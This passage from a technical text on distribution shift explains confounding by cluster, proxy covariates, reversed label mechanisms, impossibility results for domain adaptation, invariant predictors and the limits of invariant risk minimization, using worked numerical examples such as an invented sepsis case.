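Within each hospital, a weakened immune system has a logistic coefficient of +0.81. The pooled coefficient is −0.62. A new hospital that used the pooled model would treat its most vulnerable patients as its safest, even though no hospital's label mechanism had reversed. (A real change in the coefficients is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

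Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, call this problem confounding by cluster, where a cluster is a group such as a hospital or a family. In their example, heavier babies tend to have higher IQs in childhood, which may reflect social and economic differences between families. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a difference between groups also holds within them.

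One remedy is to split the covariate into the average of the person's cluster and the person's deviation from that average. In the numerical example, the deviation gets the correct slope of 1 and the average gets a slope of −2. This split is only approximate for logistic models. An alternative is conditional maximum likelihood, which compares only patients in the same hospital, so the hospitals' baselines drop out of the calculation. According to *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), researchers rarely include the cluster averages.

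Both remedies recover how patients within a hospital differ from each other, but prediction also requires the baseline of the new hospital, which neither remedy supplies. If the analyst applies the slope of −2 to the test environment above, where x averages 2, the predicted average outcome is −4. The true average is 2, and the ordinary pooled line predicts −1. The slope between groups is useful only if the hidden cause keeps moving with the covariate means as it did in training.

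### Proxies for a hidden cause

An analyst who can't record a cause may still have a proxy for it, meaning a covariate that carries information about the cause without being a cause of the outcome itself. A laboratory value can be a proxy for the severity of an infection, for example. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, ask when a model should use proxies. Their running example is

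Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise,
X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

Both causes and both noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst sees C₂ and X but not C₁.

Suppose first that all the training data come from this unshifted model. The best prediction from C₂ alone is C₂. The remaining error is C₁ plus the noise in Y, so the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. If the mean of C₁ moves by d, the squared error becomes 2 + d².

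The proxy improves on this. Adding C₂ to X gives C₁ plus the noise in X, which amounts to a noisy measurement of the hidden cause. Since the signal and the noise have equal variances, the best estimate of C₁ is half of that sum, and the prediction becomes

Ŷ = C₂ + (X + C₂)/2 = 1.5·C₂ + 0.5·X.

The remaining error is half of C₁, minus half of the noise in X, plus the noise in Y. Its mean square is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5. If the mean of C₁ shifts by d, the average prediction shifts by only d/2, so the mean squared error becomes 1.5 + d²/4.

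If the proxy itself deteriorates, for example because a laboratory's new equipment adds noise of variance d² to X, the error with the proxy is again 1.5 + d²/4. The error without the proxy stays at 2.

| Size of shift d | With X, either shift | Without X, C₁ moves by d | Without X, noise added to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 18 | 2 |

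The proxy is most valuable when the hidden cause moves, and it becomes harmful once the added noise has a standard deviation above 1.41. Restricting the model to causes of the outcome would protect it from the laboratory's added noise but make it much worse when the hidden cause moves. No set of covariates is invariant when the hidden cause moves, because the average outcome depends on the mean of C₁ whichever of the two covariates the analyst uses.

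Zuo and Wang's figures differ because they pooled training environments that had already shifted. In their simulations, C₁ shifted in a third of the environments, C₂ became noisier in another third, and X became noisier in the rest. Pooling these lowers the coefficient of X from 0.5 to about 0.46 and gives the model a non-zero intercept. By their formula, the proxy then becomes harmful at an added noise of about 2 instead of 1.41. Across all test environments, the average squared error was 3.38 with C₂ alone and 2.29 with both covariates.

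They also propose a way to choose the covariates separately for each test environment without any labels from it:

1. Fit one model for each candidate set of covariates on the pooled training data.
2. Measure the error of every model in every training environment.
3. Summarize the covariates of each environment, for instance by their standard deviations and correlation.
4. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, to pick the set with the lowest error from the summary alone.
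5. Compute the same summary from the unlabelled test covariates and use the set that the selector picks.

This method works in the example because adding noise to the proxy, X, increases the difference between the variances of X and C₂. That difference is normally 2, and moving C₁ or adding noise to C₂ does not change it. The method's average error was 2.11, lower than that of either fixed choice. It did worse than always keeping X when the training outcomes were very noisy and the data were scarce. With five cases per environment, its error was 3.96, compared with 3.34 for always keeping X. If no training environment had shifted, the method could not learn when the proxy fails, and its error equalled that of always keeping X.

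A more flexible approach lets every coefficient vary with the environment's summary. This did better in the basic simulation, with an error of 1.81, but it requires estimating far more. When Zuo and Wang added eight irrelevant covariates, its error rose to 3.02, while the selection method's error barely changed, at 2.15.

The gains on real data were smaller. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. from four weather variables, treating each day as an environment. Selecting covariates reduced the squared error from 35.08 for ordinary least squares to 33.78, and letting the coefficients vary reduced it to 30.37. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, found no invariant set, so it predicted the average, with an error of 47.44. In census data on income, with states as environments, selection lowered the error only from 0.6165 to 0.6140, a difference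 much smaller than the variation between groups of held-out states. Letting the coefficients vary, with a simple fixed summary, raised the average error to 1.18, mainly because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states.

No method can distinguish some shifts using unlabelled covariates alone. If the mean of X rises by d and nothing else about the covariates changes, the hidden cause may have moved, or the laboratory's equipment may have started to read too high. With the proxy, the squared error in the unshifted-training example is 1.5 + d²/4 in both cases. Without the proxy, the error is 2 + d² if the hidden cause moved and 2 if only the equipment changed. For a large shift, the analyst should therefore keep the proxy if the hidden cause moved and drop it if only the equipment changed, and would have to ask the laboratory which happened.

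## How a changed label mechanism misleads the pooled fit

When the label mechanism changes, a pooled model may get the probabilities wrong but still predict the more probable label, or it may get both wrong. The outcome depends on whether the change moves the decision boundary, the set of covariate values at which the two labels are equally probable.

### Which changes move the decision boundary

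This example uses a logistic mechanism with the index −1 + x₁ + x₂, whose boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The table shows two patients under six changes. Patient A has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, and patient B has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.8.

| Change | New index | New boundary | Risk for A | Risk for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 + x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Higher intercept | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
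| Both coefficients doubled | −1 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ | x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation of noise halved | −2 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ | Same line | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Weight moved from x₁ to x₂ | −1 + 2x₂ | x₂ = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Both coefficients reversed | −1 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ = −1, sides swapped | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Whole index reversed | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | Same line, sides swapped | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Only the change in the amount of noise leaves the old model still choosing the more likely label for everyone. With a yes-or-no label, halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the whole index, including the intercept, so the index keeps its sign. Doubling only the coefficients moves the boundary unless the intercept is zero. Shifting the mean of the noise is equivalent to changing the intercept.

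The first three changes also preserve the order of risk, with A above B. An analyst could repair the old model by estimating at most two numbers, a new intercept and a common factor for the coefficients. After a change in the relative weights or a reversal, A's risk is below B's, and no new intercept or positive common factor can correct the old model's ranking.

### What pooling learns when environments disagree

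The training environments may already have different label mechanisms. In that case the pooled data have a label probability of their own:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σₑ wₑ(x) · qₑ(x)

Here qₑ(x) is the probability of label 1 in environment e, and wₑ(x) is the probability that a case with covariates x came from that environment. By Bayes' rule,

wₑ(x) = sₑpₑ(x) / Σₖ sₖpₖ(x),

where sₑ is the environment's share of the training cases and pₑ(x) is how common x is there.

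Let two environments of equal size have normal covariates with means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1. The ratio of the second density to the first is exp(2x), so the weight on the second environment is

w₂(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)).

At x = 1.5 this weight is 0.95, so the covariate helps predict which environment a case came from. The weight is also a logistic curve with a coefficient of 2, which a logistic regression can fit. If every case in the second environment had label 1 and every case in the first had label 0, the pooled regression would give x a coefficient of 2, although x has no effect in either environment.

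Now the first environment has a logistic mechanism with a coefficient of −1, and the second has one with a coefficient of +1, both without an intercept.

| x | Weight on second environment | Risk in first | Risk in second | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The pooled risk is U-shaped, and a flexible model, such as a logistic regression with a suitable curved term, can approximate it. A plain logistic regression has a coefficient of zero on x and predicts the overall rate of 0.70 for everyone. Because the true pooled risk never falls below one half, the plain regression and a model that follows the risk closely both assign label 1 to nearly everyone and are right for about 70% of training cases.

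Suppose a new environment has the second environment's label mechanism but the first one's covariate mean, −1. The training data included this mechanism, but with a different mean. At x = −1.5 the flexible model predicts a risk of 0.79, while the true risk is 0.18. Accuracy falls to about 30%. The model fails because x = −1.5 indicated the first environment in training and no longer does. If the training environments had shared one label mechanism, the same shift in the mean would not have harmed a correctly specified model.

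Small mean shifts in many covariates can reveal the environment too. If one covariate's mean differs by half a standard deviation between two equally large environments, the best guess of a case's origin is right 60% of the time. With 40 independent covariates that each differ by this much, it is right 94% of the time. A flexible pooled model with many covariates can therefore come close to fitting each environment separately. It can then perform well on held-out cases from the same environments without having learned anything that holds in a new one.

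### A reversed coefficient and a shifted mean

In the next example, the training data contain no disagreement. The analyst fits a logistic model to cases around x = 1.5 and gets a coefficient of 1.5 with no intercept. In the test environment, the cases lie around x = −1.5 and the true coefficient is −2. For a typical test case, the model's index is −2.25, so it predicts label 1 with a probability of about 0.10. The true index is +3, so the true probability of label 1 is about 0.95.

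The next table changes the ingredients separately before it combines them.

| What differs from training | x | True coefficient | Predicted | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Covariate mean | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Link (probit) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Size of coefficient | 1.5 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Sign of coefficient | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Sign and size | 1.5 | −2 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
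| Mean, sign and size | −1.5 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Nearly all the error comes from the change in the coefficient's sign. Reversing the sign opens a gap of 0.81 between the predicted and true probabilities, and the larger coefficient widens it to 0.86. Moving the mean as well does not widen the gap further, because 1.5 and −1.5 are equally far from the boundary at zero.

A different mean shift would have changed the size of the prediction errors. At x = 0.5 the model predicts 0.68 but the true probability is 0.27, while at the boundary, x = 0, both are 0.5. A reversal therefore causes larger errors when the mean shifts away from the boundary, and can be hidden when it shifts towards it.

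If the covariate has a standard deviation of 1 in both environments, accuracy drops from about 86% in training to about 10% in the test environment. Reversing every prediction would raise test accuracy to about 90%. The covariate is still as useful as before, but the analyst doesn't know the direction of its relationship with the label in the test environment.

The analyst could hardly have foreseen the reversal from the training data. Only about one training case in 740 lies below −1.5, so even without a reversal, the prediction there would depend on assuming that the logistic curve still holds.

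### Why prediction needs an assumption

Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this problem. The argument has four premises:

1. The analyst has labelled cases from the training environments and only covariates from the test environment.
2. There are two possible test environments with the same distribution of covariates. Wherever label 1 has probability q(x) in the first, it has probability 1 − q(x) in the second.
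3. Nothing the analyst knows or assumes rules out either of them.
4. A predictor can depend only on what the analyst has.

The analyst has the same information in both environments, so any predictor gives the same predictions in both. A prediction that is right with probability r in one environment is right with probability 1 − r in the other. The two accuracies therefore sum to one, so no predictor can guarantee accuracy above 50% in both.

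More training data may change the predictor, but the change is the same for both test environments. More unlabelled test data only give a more precise estimate of the covariate distribution, which the two environments share. Predicting probabilities instead of labels does not help either, because the squared errors in the two environments average at least 0.25, which can be achieved without any data by predicting one half for everyone.

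The usual solution is to reject the third premise. An analyst might assume that no probability changes by more than 0.1, which would rule out one of the environments unless all the probabilities are close to one half. Du and Xiang instead require that the label have at least one recorded effect. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) builds on a related assumption for logistic mechanisms whose coefficients vary.

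In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved results of this kind for every learning method that has no labelled test cases. They showed that a learner can fail even when the label probabilities are the same in both environments. It also needs similar covariate distributions and a rule in its model class that does well in both environments. They also constructed pairs of tasks that an analyst cannot distinguish using the covariates. Reweighting the training cases greatly improves the predictions in one task and makes them much worse in the other.

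Making the covariate distributions match can make the label mechanism differ between environments. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the training covariate is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. The test covariate is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A single rule, label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, is perfect in both environments. But if the analyst adds 1 to the training values and subtracts 1 from the test values, both sets lie between 0 and 1 and have opposite labels. Every rule's two error rates then sum to one, so a rule that is perfect in training is wrong for every test case. The transformation removed the information that the original covariate values gave about which environment a case came from.

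### Accuracy is as hard to know as the labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that finding out how badly a model is doing in the test environment is, in general, no easier than improving it. Unlabelled test data determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the analyst's assumptions also determine the label probabilities in that environment.

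The invented sepsis example makes this concrete. The share of patients with weakened immune systems is 20% in the training hospitals and 40% in the new hospital's records. That difference fits both of these explanations:

| Assumption about the new hospital | Risk, weakened | Risk, others | Share with sepsis | Accuracy of old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk for each kind of patient (covariate shift) | 60% | 10% | 30% | 78% |
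| Same mix of patients within each label (label shift) | 90% | 40% | 60% | 72% |

The second row follows from the training data, where 60% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it have weakened immune systems. At those rates, 60% of patients must have sepsis for 40% overall to have weakened immune systems. The unlabelled records can't show which row is right, and a hospital with a new label mechanism may match neither.

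Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method called average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of training cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases, then estimates test accuracy as the share of test cases above the same threshold. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the reversal example, however, it would estimate an accuracy of about 86% when the true figure is about 10%. The model's confidence depends only on the distance of x from zero, which has the same distribution whether x is centered on 1.5 or −1.5.

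### Do real mechanisms reverse?

Two environments with exactly opposite labels are probably an artificial case, since real mechanisms rarely reverse completely, but individual relations do change sign.

Voting is one example. *Brahmin Left Versus Merchant Right* (Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty, 2021) combines surveys from more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies. For the 12 countries with data since the 1960s, it compares the most educated 10% of voters with everyone else, controlling for income, age, religion and other characteristics. In the 1960s, the most educated were 15 percentage points less likely to vote for left-wing parties. The gap then moved by about five points per decade, and by 2016–2020 they were 10 points more likely to do so. High-income voters were less likely to vote for the left throughout.

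A model fitted to all six periods with equal weight would put the education gap at about −2.5 points, as if education hardly mattered. Shifts in the recorded covariates account for little of the reversal, since changes in the make-up of the education groups explain only 16% to 17% of it. Gethin and colleagues link the reversal to parties' growing emphasis on issues such as migration and the environment, though they can't establish the cause from their data. An analyst who records only voters' characteristics would see a change in what the parties offer as a change in the voters' label mechanism. But this reversal took decades, so an analyst who refitted the model after every election would have followed it fairly closely.

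Such gradual correction is not possible when the label mechanism differs between places. *Socioeconomic Status and Obesity* (Autret and Bekelman, 2024) reviewed ten earlier reviews of cross-sectional studies. People of higher status were more likely to have obesity in low-income countries and less likely in high-income ones. In middle-income countries the relation was flat or inconsistent. If the analyst measures status by income on a common scale, the covariate mean falls and the sign of the relation reverses when a model is moved from a rich country to a poor one, as in the reversal example. These associations are not proven effects of status, but a predictive model relies on them either way.

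Less dramatic changes seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of training and test environments in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, changes in the distribution of the label given the covariates accounted for more than half of the drop. Such changes accounted for 89% of a 10-point drop for an income model trained on California and tested on Puerto Rico, but only 13% of a 6-point drop for a public health insurance model trained on 2010 data and tested on 2017 data. Liu and colleagues suspect missing covariates, so many of these cases may involve a shift in a hidden cause rather than a new label mechanism. The study doesn't show how many coefficients changed sign.

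*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs and again found this kind of change was the most common. Methods designed to be robust to distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones.

The impossibility argument doesn't depend on how often reversals happen. The belief that they are rare in some field is itself an assumption about how the environments are related. It may be reasonable, but it has to come from knowledge of the field, because the unlabelled test data can't support it.

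### Finding the change with test labels

Detecting a complete reversal takes very few labels. In the reversal example, ten labelled test cases would nearly always be enough, because the model would probably get three or fewer right. If its accuracy were still 86%, the chance of a result that poor would be less than one in 10,000.

A change that affects only some patients is harder to find, because overall accuracy may barely change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* introduces a framework for this problem called SHIFT, which requires labelled data from both environments. The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup that matters, such as 5% of cases, and the largest acceptable loss of performance. The framework then runs separate tests for covariate shift and for outcome shift, its term for a change in how the label depends on the covariates.

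The test for outcome shift works as follows:

1. Split the labelled data from each environment into two parts.
2. On the first part, estimate the model's expected loss for each kind of case in each environment.
3. Form a subgroup from the cases whose estimated loss has risen by more than the acceptable amount.
4. On the second part, test whether the rise in that subgroup really exceeds this amount.

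The split matters because a subgroup chosen for its bad results tends to look bad in the data used to choose it. In the sepsis example, the preventive antibiotics raise the old model's error rate by 40 percentage points for patients with weakened immune systems but by eight points overall, so a test on that subgroup has a much larger change to detect.

If the framework finds an affected subgroup, a second stage looks for the covariates behind the change. For each candidate set, it tests whether the new label probabilities could depend only on those covariates and the old predicted risk. It flags the set if the test fails to reject this explanation. A flag is only tentative evidence, because a test on few cases may fail to reject a wrong explanation.

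In one simulation, the label mechanism changed only for cases with extreme values of one of the ten covariates. With 8,000 labelled cases from each environment, the framework detected the change in 56% of the simulated datasets, while two general-purpose tests detected it in 26% and 6%. In another simulation, one coefficient fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and another fell from 0.5 to 0.4, which lowered accuracy by 5.9%. The framework correctly flagged the first covariate and ignored the second, whose effect was below the acceptable limit.

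One of the framework's tests on real data used a neural network to predict public health insurance coverage. The training data came from 3,166 people in Nebraska and the test data from 12,000 people in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% overall, but by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. The second stage flagged demographic variables as a possible explanation.

The study then compared ways to update the model, using the same ranking measure as for the Epic sepsis model. The original model scored 0.692 in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone on all variables raised the score to 0.730, and updating only the affected subgroup and the demographic variables raised it to 0.748. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

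In a second case, the accuracy of a model that predicted unplanned hospital readmissions fell by 6.1% when the model was moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves disadvantaged patients. The framework flagged the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both the covariate shift and the outcome shift. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test no longer found a subgroup that the covariate shift had significantly harmed.

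## What an invariant predictor guarantees

Analysts who have no test labels commonly assume that the label depends on some covariates in the same way in every environment, even if everything else changes. A predictor that uses only those covariates then has a provable worst-case advantage, but a narrower one than people often assume.

### Invariant sets

A set S of covariates is invariant if the label has the same conditional distribution given those covariates in every environment under consideration. Writing X_S for the covariates in S, this means

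Pₑ(Y | X_S = x) = Pₖ(Y | X_S = x)

for any two environments e and k and every value x. Stabilized regression, a method that Pfister and colleagues published in 2021, needs only a weaker property: the conditional mean E(Y | X_S = x) must be the same.

The two definitions differ for numerical outcomes. If Y = x + noise and the noise has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in another, x satisfies the weak definition but not the strong one. A model fitted at the first hospital predicts the right averages at the second, but its prediction intervals are half as wide as they should be. For a yes-or-no label, the definitions are equivalent because the mean is the probability of label 1, which determines the whole distribution.

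The direct causes of the label form an invariant set if the label mechanism stays the same. To see why, write the label's equation as

Y = h(X_causes, ε).

Once the causes have the value x, only the noise ε is still random. The distribution of h(x, ε) depends only on the function h and the distribution of ε, so environments that share both also share the conditional distribution, however far the means of the causes move. This requires the noise to be independent of the recorded causes. An unrecorded cause can count as part of the noise if it is independent of the recorded ones and its distribution is the same in every environment.

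Predictors that are effects of the label are less dependable. In the invented sepsis example, suppose that 90% of training patients with sepsis have a fever, as do 10% of those without it. A patient with a weakened immune system and no fever then has a 14% risk of sepsis. If the new hospital gives fever-lowering drugs early, so that only 30% of its patients with sepsis have a fever, the same patient's risk is 54%. Immune status and fever together are therefore not invariant, although immune status alone still is, with a risk of 60% for patients with weakened immune systems and 10% for the others.

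### The worst-case theorem

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that the invariant predictor

f_S(x) = E(Y | X_S = x_S)

has the smallest possible worst-case squared error. The worst case is over all test distributions in which the label has the same conditional distribution given X_S as in training. (They also require the distributions to have densities and the competing predictors to be continuous.) Everything else about the test environment may change.

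The proof imagines an adversary who chooses the test environment after seeing the predictor:

1. Take any competing predictor f and any allowed test environment Q.
2. The adversary builds a second environment P. It has the same joint distribution of X_S and Y as Q, but the remaining covariates X_N are now independent of both: p(x, y) = q(x_S, y) · q(x_N).
3. P is also allowed, because the label still depends on X_S as before.
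4. In P, the remaining covariates carry no information about the label. For any fixed value of X_N, the competitor f is just some function of X_S, so it cannot beat the conditional mean f_S.
5. The invariant predictor ignores X_N, so it has the same error in P as in Q.

For every environment Q, there is therefore an environment P in which f does at least as badly as f_S does in Q, so f cannot have a better worst case than f_S. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) extends the theorem to yes-or-no labels and to any loss for which the mean is the best prediction, including log loss.

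The next table compares two predictors trained in the original sepsis hospitals. The mix of patients is the same in every row, and only the fever readings change.

| Fever in the test hospital | Squared error, immune status only | Squared error, immune status and fever |
|---|---|---|
| As in training (90% of sepsis patients) | 0.120 | 0.062 |
| In 80% of sepsis patients | 0.120 | 0.076 |
| In 30% of sepsis patients | 0.120 | 0.149 |
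| At random, in 26% of all patients | 0.120 | 0.194 |

The last row is the adversary's environment from the proof. Using fever as a predictor halves the error in training, and it still helps in other environments until fewer than about half of the patients with sepsis have a fever.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also give an example in which the invariant predictor has lower error than the pooled regression on average, not only in the worst case. In it, one covariate is an effect of the label, with a coefficient that varies randomly around zero between environments, so the pooled regression relies on a relation that new environments don't share. If the coefficient varies around another value, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to have lower average error only when the variation is large enough.

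The theorem does not determine which invariant set the analyst should use. If 20% of patients have sepsis in every hospital, even the empty set is invariant, and the corresponding predictor assigns every patient a 20% risk. That predictor is also worst-case optimal, but over a wider class of environments, including ones where the relation between immune status and sepsis is reversed. As Kühne and colleagues point out, an invariant set can protect against shifts that could never occur.

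### When the analyst gets a warning

The theorem assumes that the conditional distribution of the label given X_S is the same in the test environment as in the training environments. The analyst can test whether the training environments share this distribution, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that the analyst cannot tell from training data whether the test environment shares it too.

Suppose some training hospitals already give preventive antibiotics to patients with weakened immune systems, so these patients' risk of sepsis is 20% there and 60% elsewhere. Immune status is then not an invariant set, and neither is the empty set, because the overall sepsis rate is 12% in some hospitals and 20% in others. When the label mechanism varies like this, there is typically no invariant set, and with enough data a test will reject every candidate. If the software reports this, the analyst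 knows that the assumption is wrong. The algorithm of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, however, still returns the set with the largest p-value.

Now suppose that only the test hospital gives the antibiotics. Immune status passes every test on the training data, and more training data only strengthen the evidence for it. The model predicts a risk of 60% where the true risk is 20%, and the analyst could not have foreseen this error from the training data.

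A variable caused by the label can also pass the invariance test without warning if it happens to behave the same way in all the training environments. If fever depends on sepsis in the same way in every training hospital, immune status and fever together pass the test, and the model will use both. In a simulation by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues in which nothing differed between the training environments, their algorithm systematically selected every covariate, including those that later shifts could make misleading.

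### Missing causes and unfamiliar covariates

The theorem requires only invariance, not causal knowledge. But the usual reason to expect invariance is that the set contains the direct causes of Y, and that reason fails if a hidden cause of Y also affects a recorded one. In the earlier example, x = H + noise and Y = x + H + noise, where H is hidden and each of the three random terms has variance 1. If something unrelated to H raises the mean of x from 0 to 3, the average outcome at x = 3 falls from 4.5 to 3, because x = 3 no longer indicates a high H. The set {x} is therefore not invariant. The empty set isn't invariant either, because the overall average outcome rises from 0 to 3.

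The theorem also concerns the true conditional mean, but the analyst has only an estimate from the training data. In the earlier example, where the outcome is x² plus noise, x is an invariant set, but the straight line fitted near x = 1 was far too low at x = 3. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a linear relation, and Kühne and colleagues do not address extrapolation beyond the training covariates. A wrong link function causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

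### Correct probabilities with unequal errors

An invariant predictor performs equally well in every environment when the noise is additive. If Y = g(x) + ε, the prediction g(x) misses by ε wherever x lies, so its squared error is constant. *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* (Henzi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this remains true when a hidden cause links x to ε, provided the environments change only x. In the hidden-cause example above, predicting Y by x alone leaves an error of H plus noise, so the squared error is 2 in every environment even though no invariant set exists.

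Yes-or-no labels behave differently because a label with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Even a perfect logistic model therefore has a squared error of 0.25 for cases with an index of 0, compared with about 0.045 for cases with an index of 3. If a shift in the covariate means moves cases from one index value to the other, the error changes more than fivefold, even though every predicted probability stays correct.

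This also weakens the worst-case theorem for such labels. If the index can be zero, the adversary can choose an environment in which nearly every patient has a risk close to one half, so the invariant predictor's worst-case squared error is 0.25. Predicting one half for everyone has the same worst-case error, so the two are equally good by the theorem's criterion.

The definition of invariance implies a more useful guarantee. In every environment that shares the conditional distribution, the invariant predictor is calibrated, and no other predictor based on the same covariates has a lower expected squared error or log loss. The constant prediction of one half has neither property.

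Henzi and colleagues studied forecasts of the whole distribution of a numerical outcome. Their model is

Y = μ(x₁) + σ(x₂)·ε,

where ε is standard normal and σ sets the spread. They proved that if μ can take any value and σ any positive value, no strictly proper loss is constant under all changes to the covariates, even for the true distribution. (A loss is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimizes its expected value.) The difficulty is that some values of x₂ make the outcome harder to predict than others, and a strictly proper loss registers this.

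The average loss can stay constant if the shifts are restricted. The log loss of the true distribution equals ln σ(x) plus a term that doesn't depend on the spread. If σ(x) = exp(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂), raising one covariate's mean by 2 increases the average log loss by 1, unless the other's mean falls by 2, which leaves the average unchanged.

Some methods, such as risk extrapolation (REx), try to equalize losses across the training environments by penalizing differences between the losses. Such a penalty can make a correct model incorrect. The sepsis model's probabilities were exactly right, but its squared error was 0.120 in the ordinary hospital and 0.180 at the cancer centre, so any method that requires equal errors would have to change the model.

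### When shifts are limited

The adversary in the theorem can make any covariate outside the set useless. Real shifts are usually milder, and a predictor that ignores those covariates may then be less accurate than it could be. In the fever table, the predictor that ignores them has almost twice the error of the other predictor in the training hospitals.

The hidden-cause example shows the same trade-off. If the mean of x is m, a line through the origin with slope 1.5 has a squared error of 1.5 + m²/4, while the line with the causal slope of 1 has an error of 2 for every m. The first line has the lower error when m is within about 1.41 of zero.

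An analyst can also choose something in between. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, developed an estimator for two training environments with a setting γ that controls how large a shift it should withstand. Suppose the mean of x is 0 in the first environment and 3 in the second. The average of x² is then 2 and 11, and the average of xY is 3 and 12. The ratio of the differences is (12 − 3)/(11 − 2) = 1, which is the causal slope. The ratio of the sums is 15/13, which is the pooled slope without an intercept. The estimator combines them:

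slope = (15 + 9γ) / (13 + 9γ).

It gives slopes of 1.15 at γ = 0, 1.09 at γ = 1 and 1.02 at γ = 10. Berarducci and colleagues proved that each slope minimizes the worst-case squared error over environments whose second moments (the averages of x², xY and Y²) stay within a bound that widens with γ. This guarantee needs no causal assumptions, but interpreting the limiting slope as γ grows as a causal effect does, including the assumption that the average outcome given the causes is invariant.

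The problem is harder when the test environment shifts a covariate that never shifted in training. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, show that in a linear model with hidden causes, the training data determine the causal coefficients only in the directions that shifted. Several models then fit the training data equally well but imply different errors in the test environment. They therefore look for the predictor with the smallest worst-case error across these models. In their experiments, the gap between the error of older robust methods and the lowest achievable error widened as the share of new directions grew.

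A predictor that isn't based on an invariant set can have a lower error in every environment than one that is. In an example by Kühne and colleagues, retold here as a medical test, half of all patients have a disease. The test has an accurate version, which is always right, and a cheap version, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each hospital decides who gets which version, and the decision may depend on how ill the patient is. No set containing the test result or its version is invariant, because the probability of disease given either one depends on the hospital's policy. The only invariant set is therefore the empty set, and its predictor assigns every patient a probability of one half, for a squared error of 0.25. But a doctor who predicts 0.9 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one has an error of at most 0.09 in every hospital. The adversary's environment, in which the test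 is pure noise, cannot occur here because hospitals control only which version a patient gets.

### Invariant risk minimization

Selecting covariates makes little sense for data such as images, where individual pixels mean little. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead learns a transformation of the inputs. It searches for the most predictive features for which the same final regression is optimal in every training environment.

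Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed when this works. In their model, invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the means of environmental features depend on both the label and the environment. They proved that in the linear case IRM is guaranteed to find the invariant features only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, there is generally a solution that uses environmental features, meets IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor.

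For example, suppose the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and two environmental features are independent and normal with variance 1. Their means are 2y and 0 in the first environment and 0 and 2y in the second. Neither feature has a stable relationship with y, and neither does the pair. But their sum has mean 2y and variance 2 in both environments, so the same regression on the sum is optimal in both and classifies 92% of cases correctly. In a test environment where both means are −y, the sum has mean −2y and the regression classifies only 8% correctly. If that environment had been in the training data, the sum would not have met IRM's invariance condition.

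The problem is worse with nonlinear features. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that nearly satisfies IRM's objective and is almost identical to the invariant one on the training data. Once the means of the environmental features move far enough from their training values, it makes the same predictions on nearly all test cases as a classifier trained on the pooled data in the ordinary way. IRM can therefore fail under a large mean shift, the kind of change it was supposed to handle.

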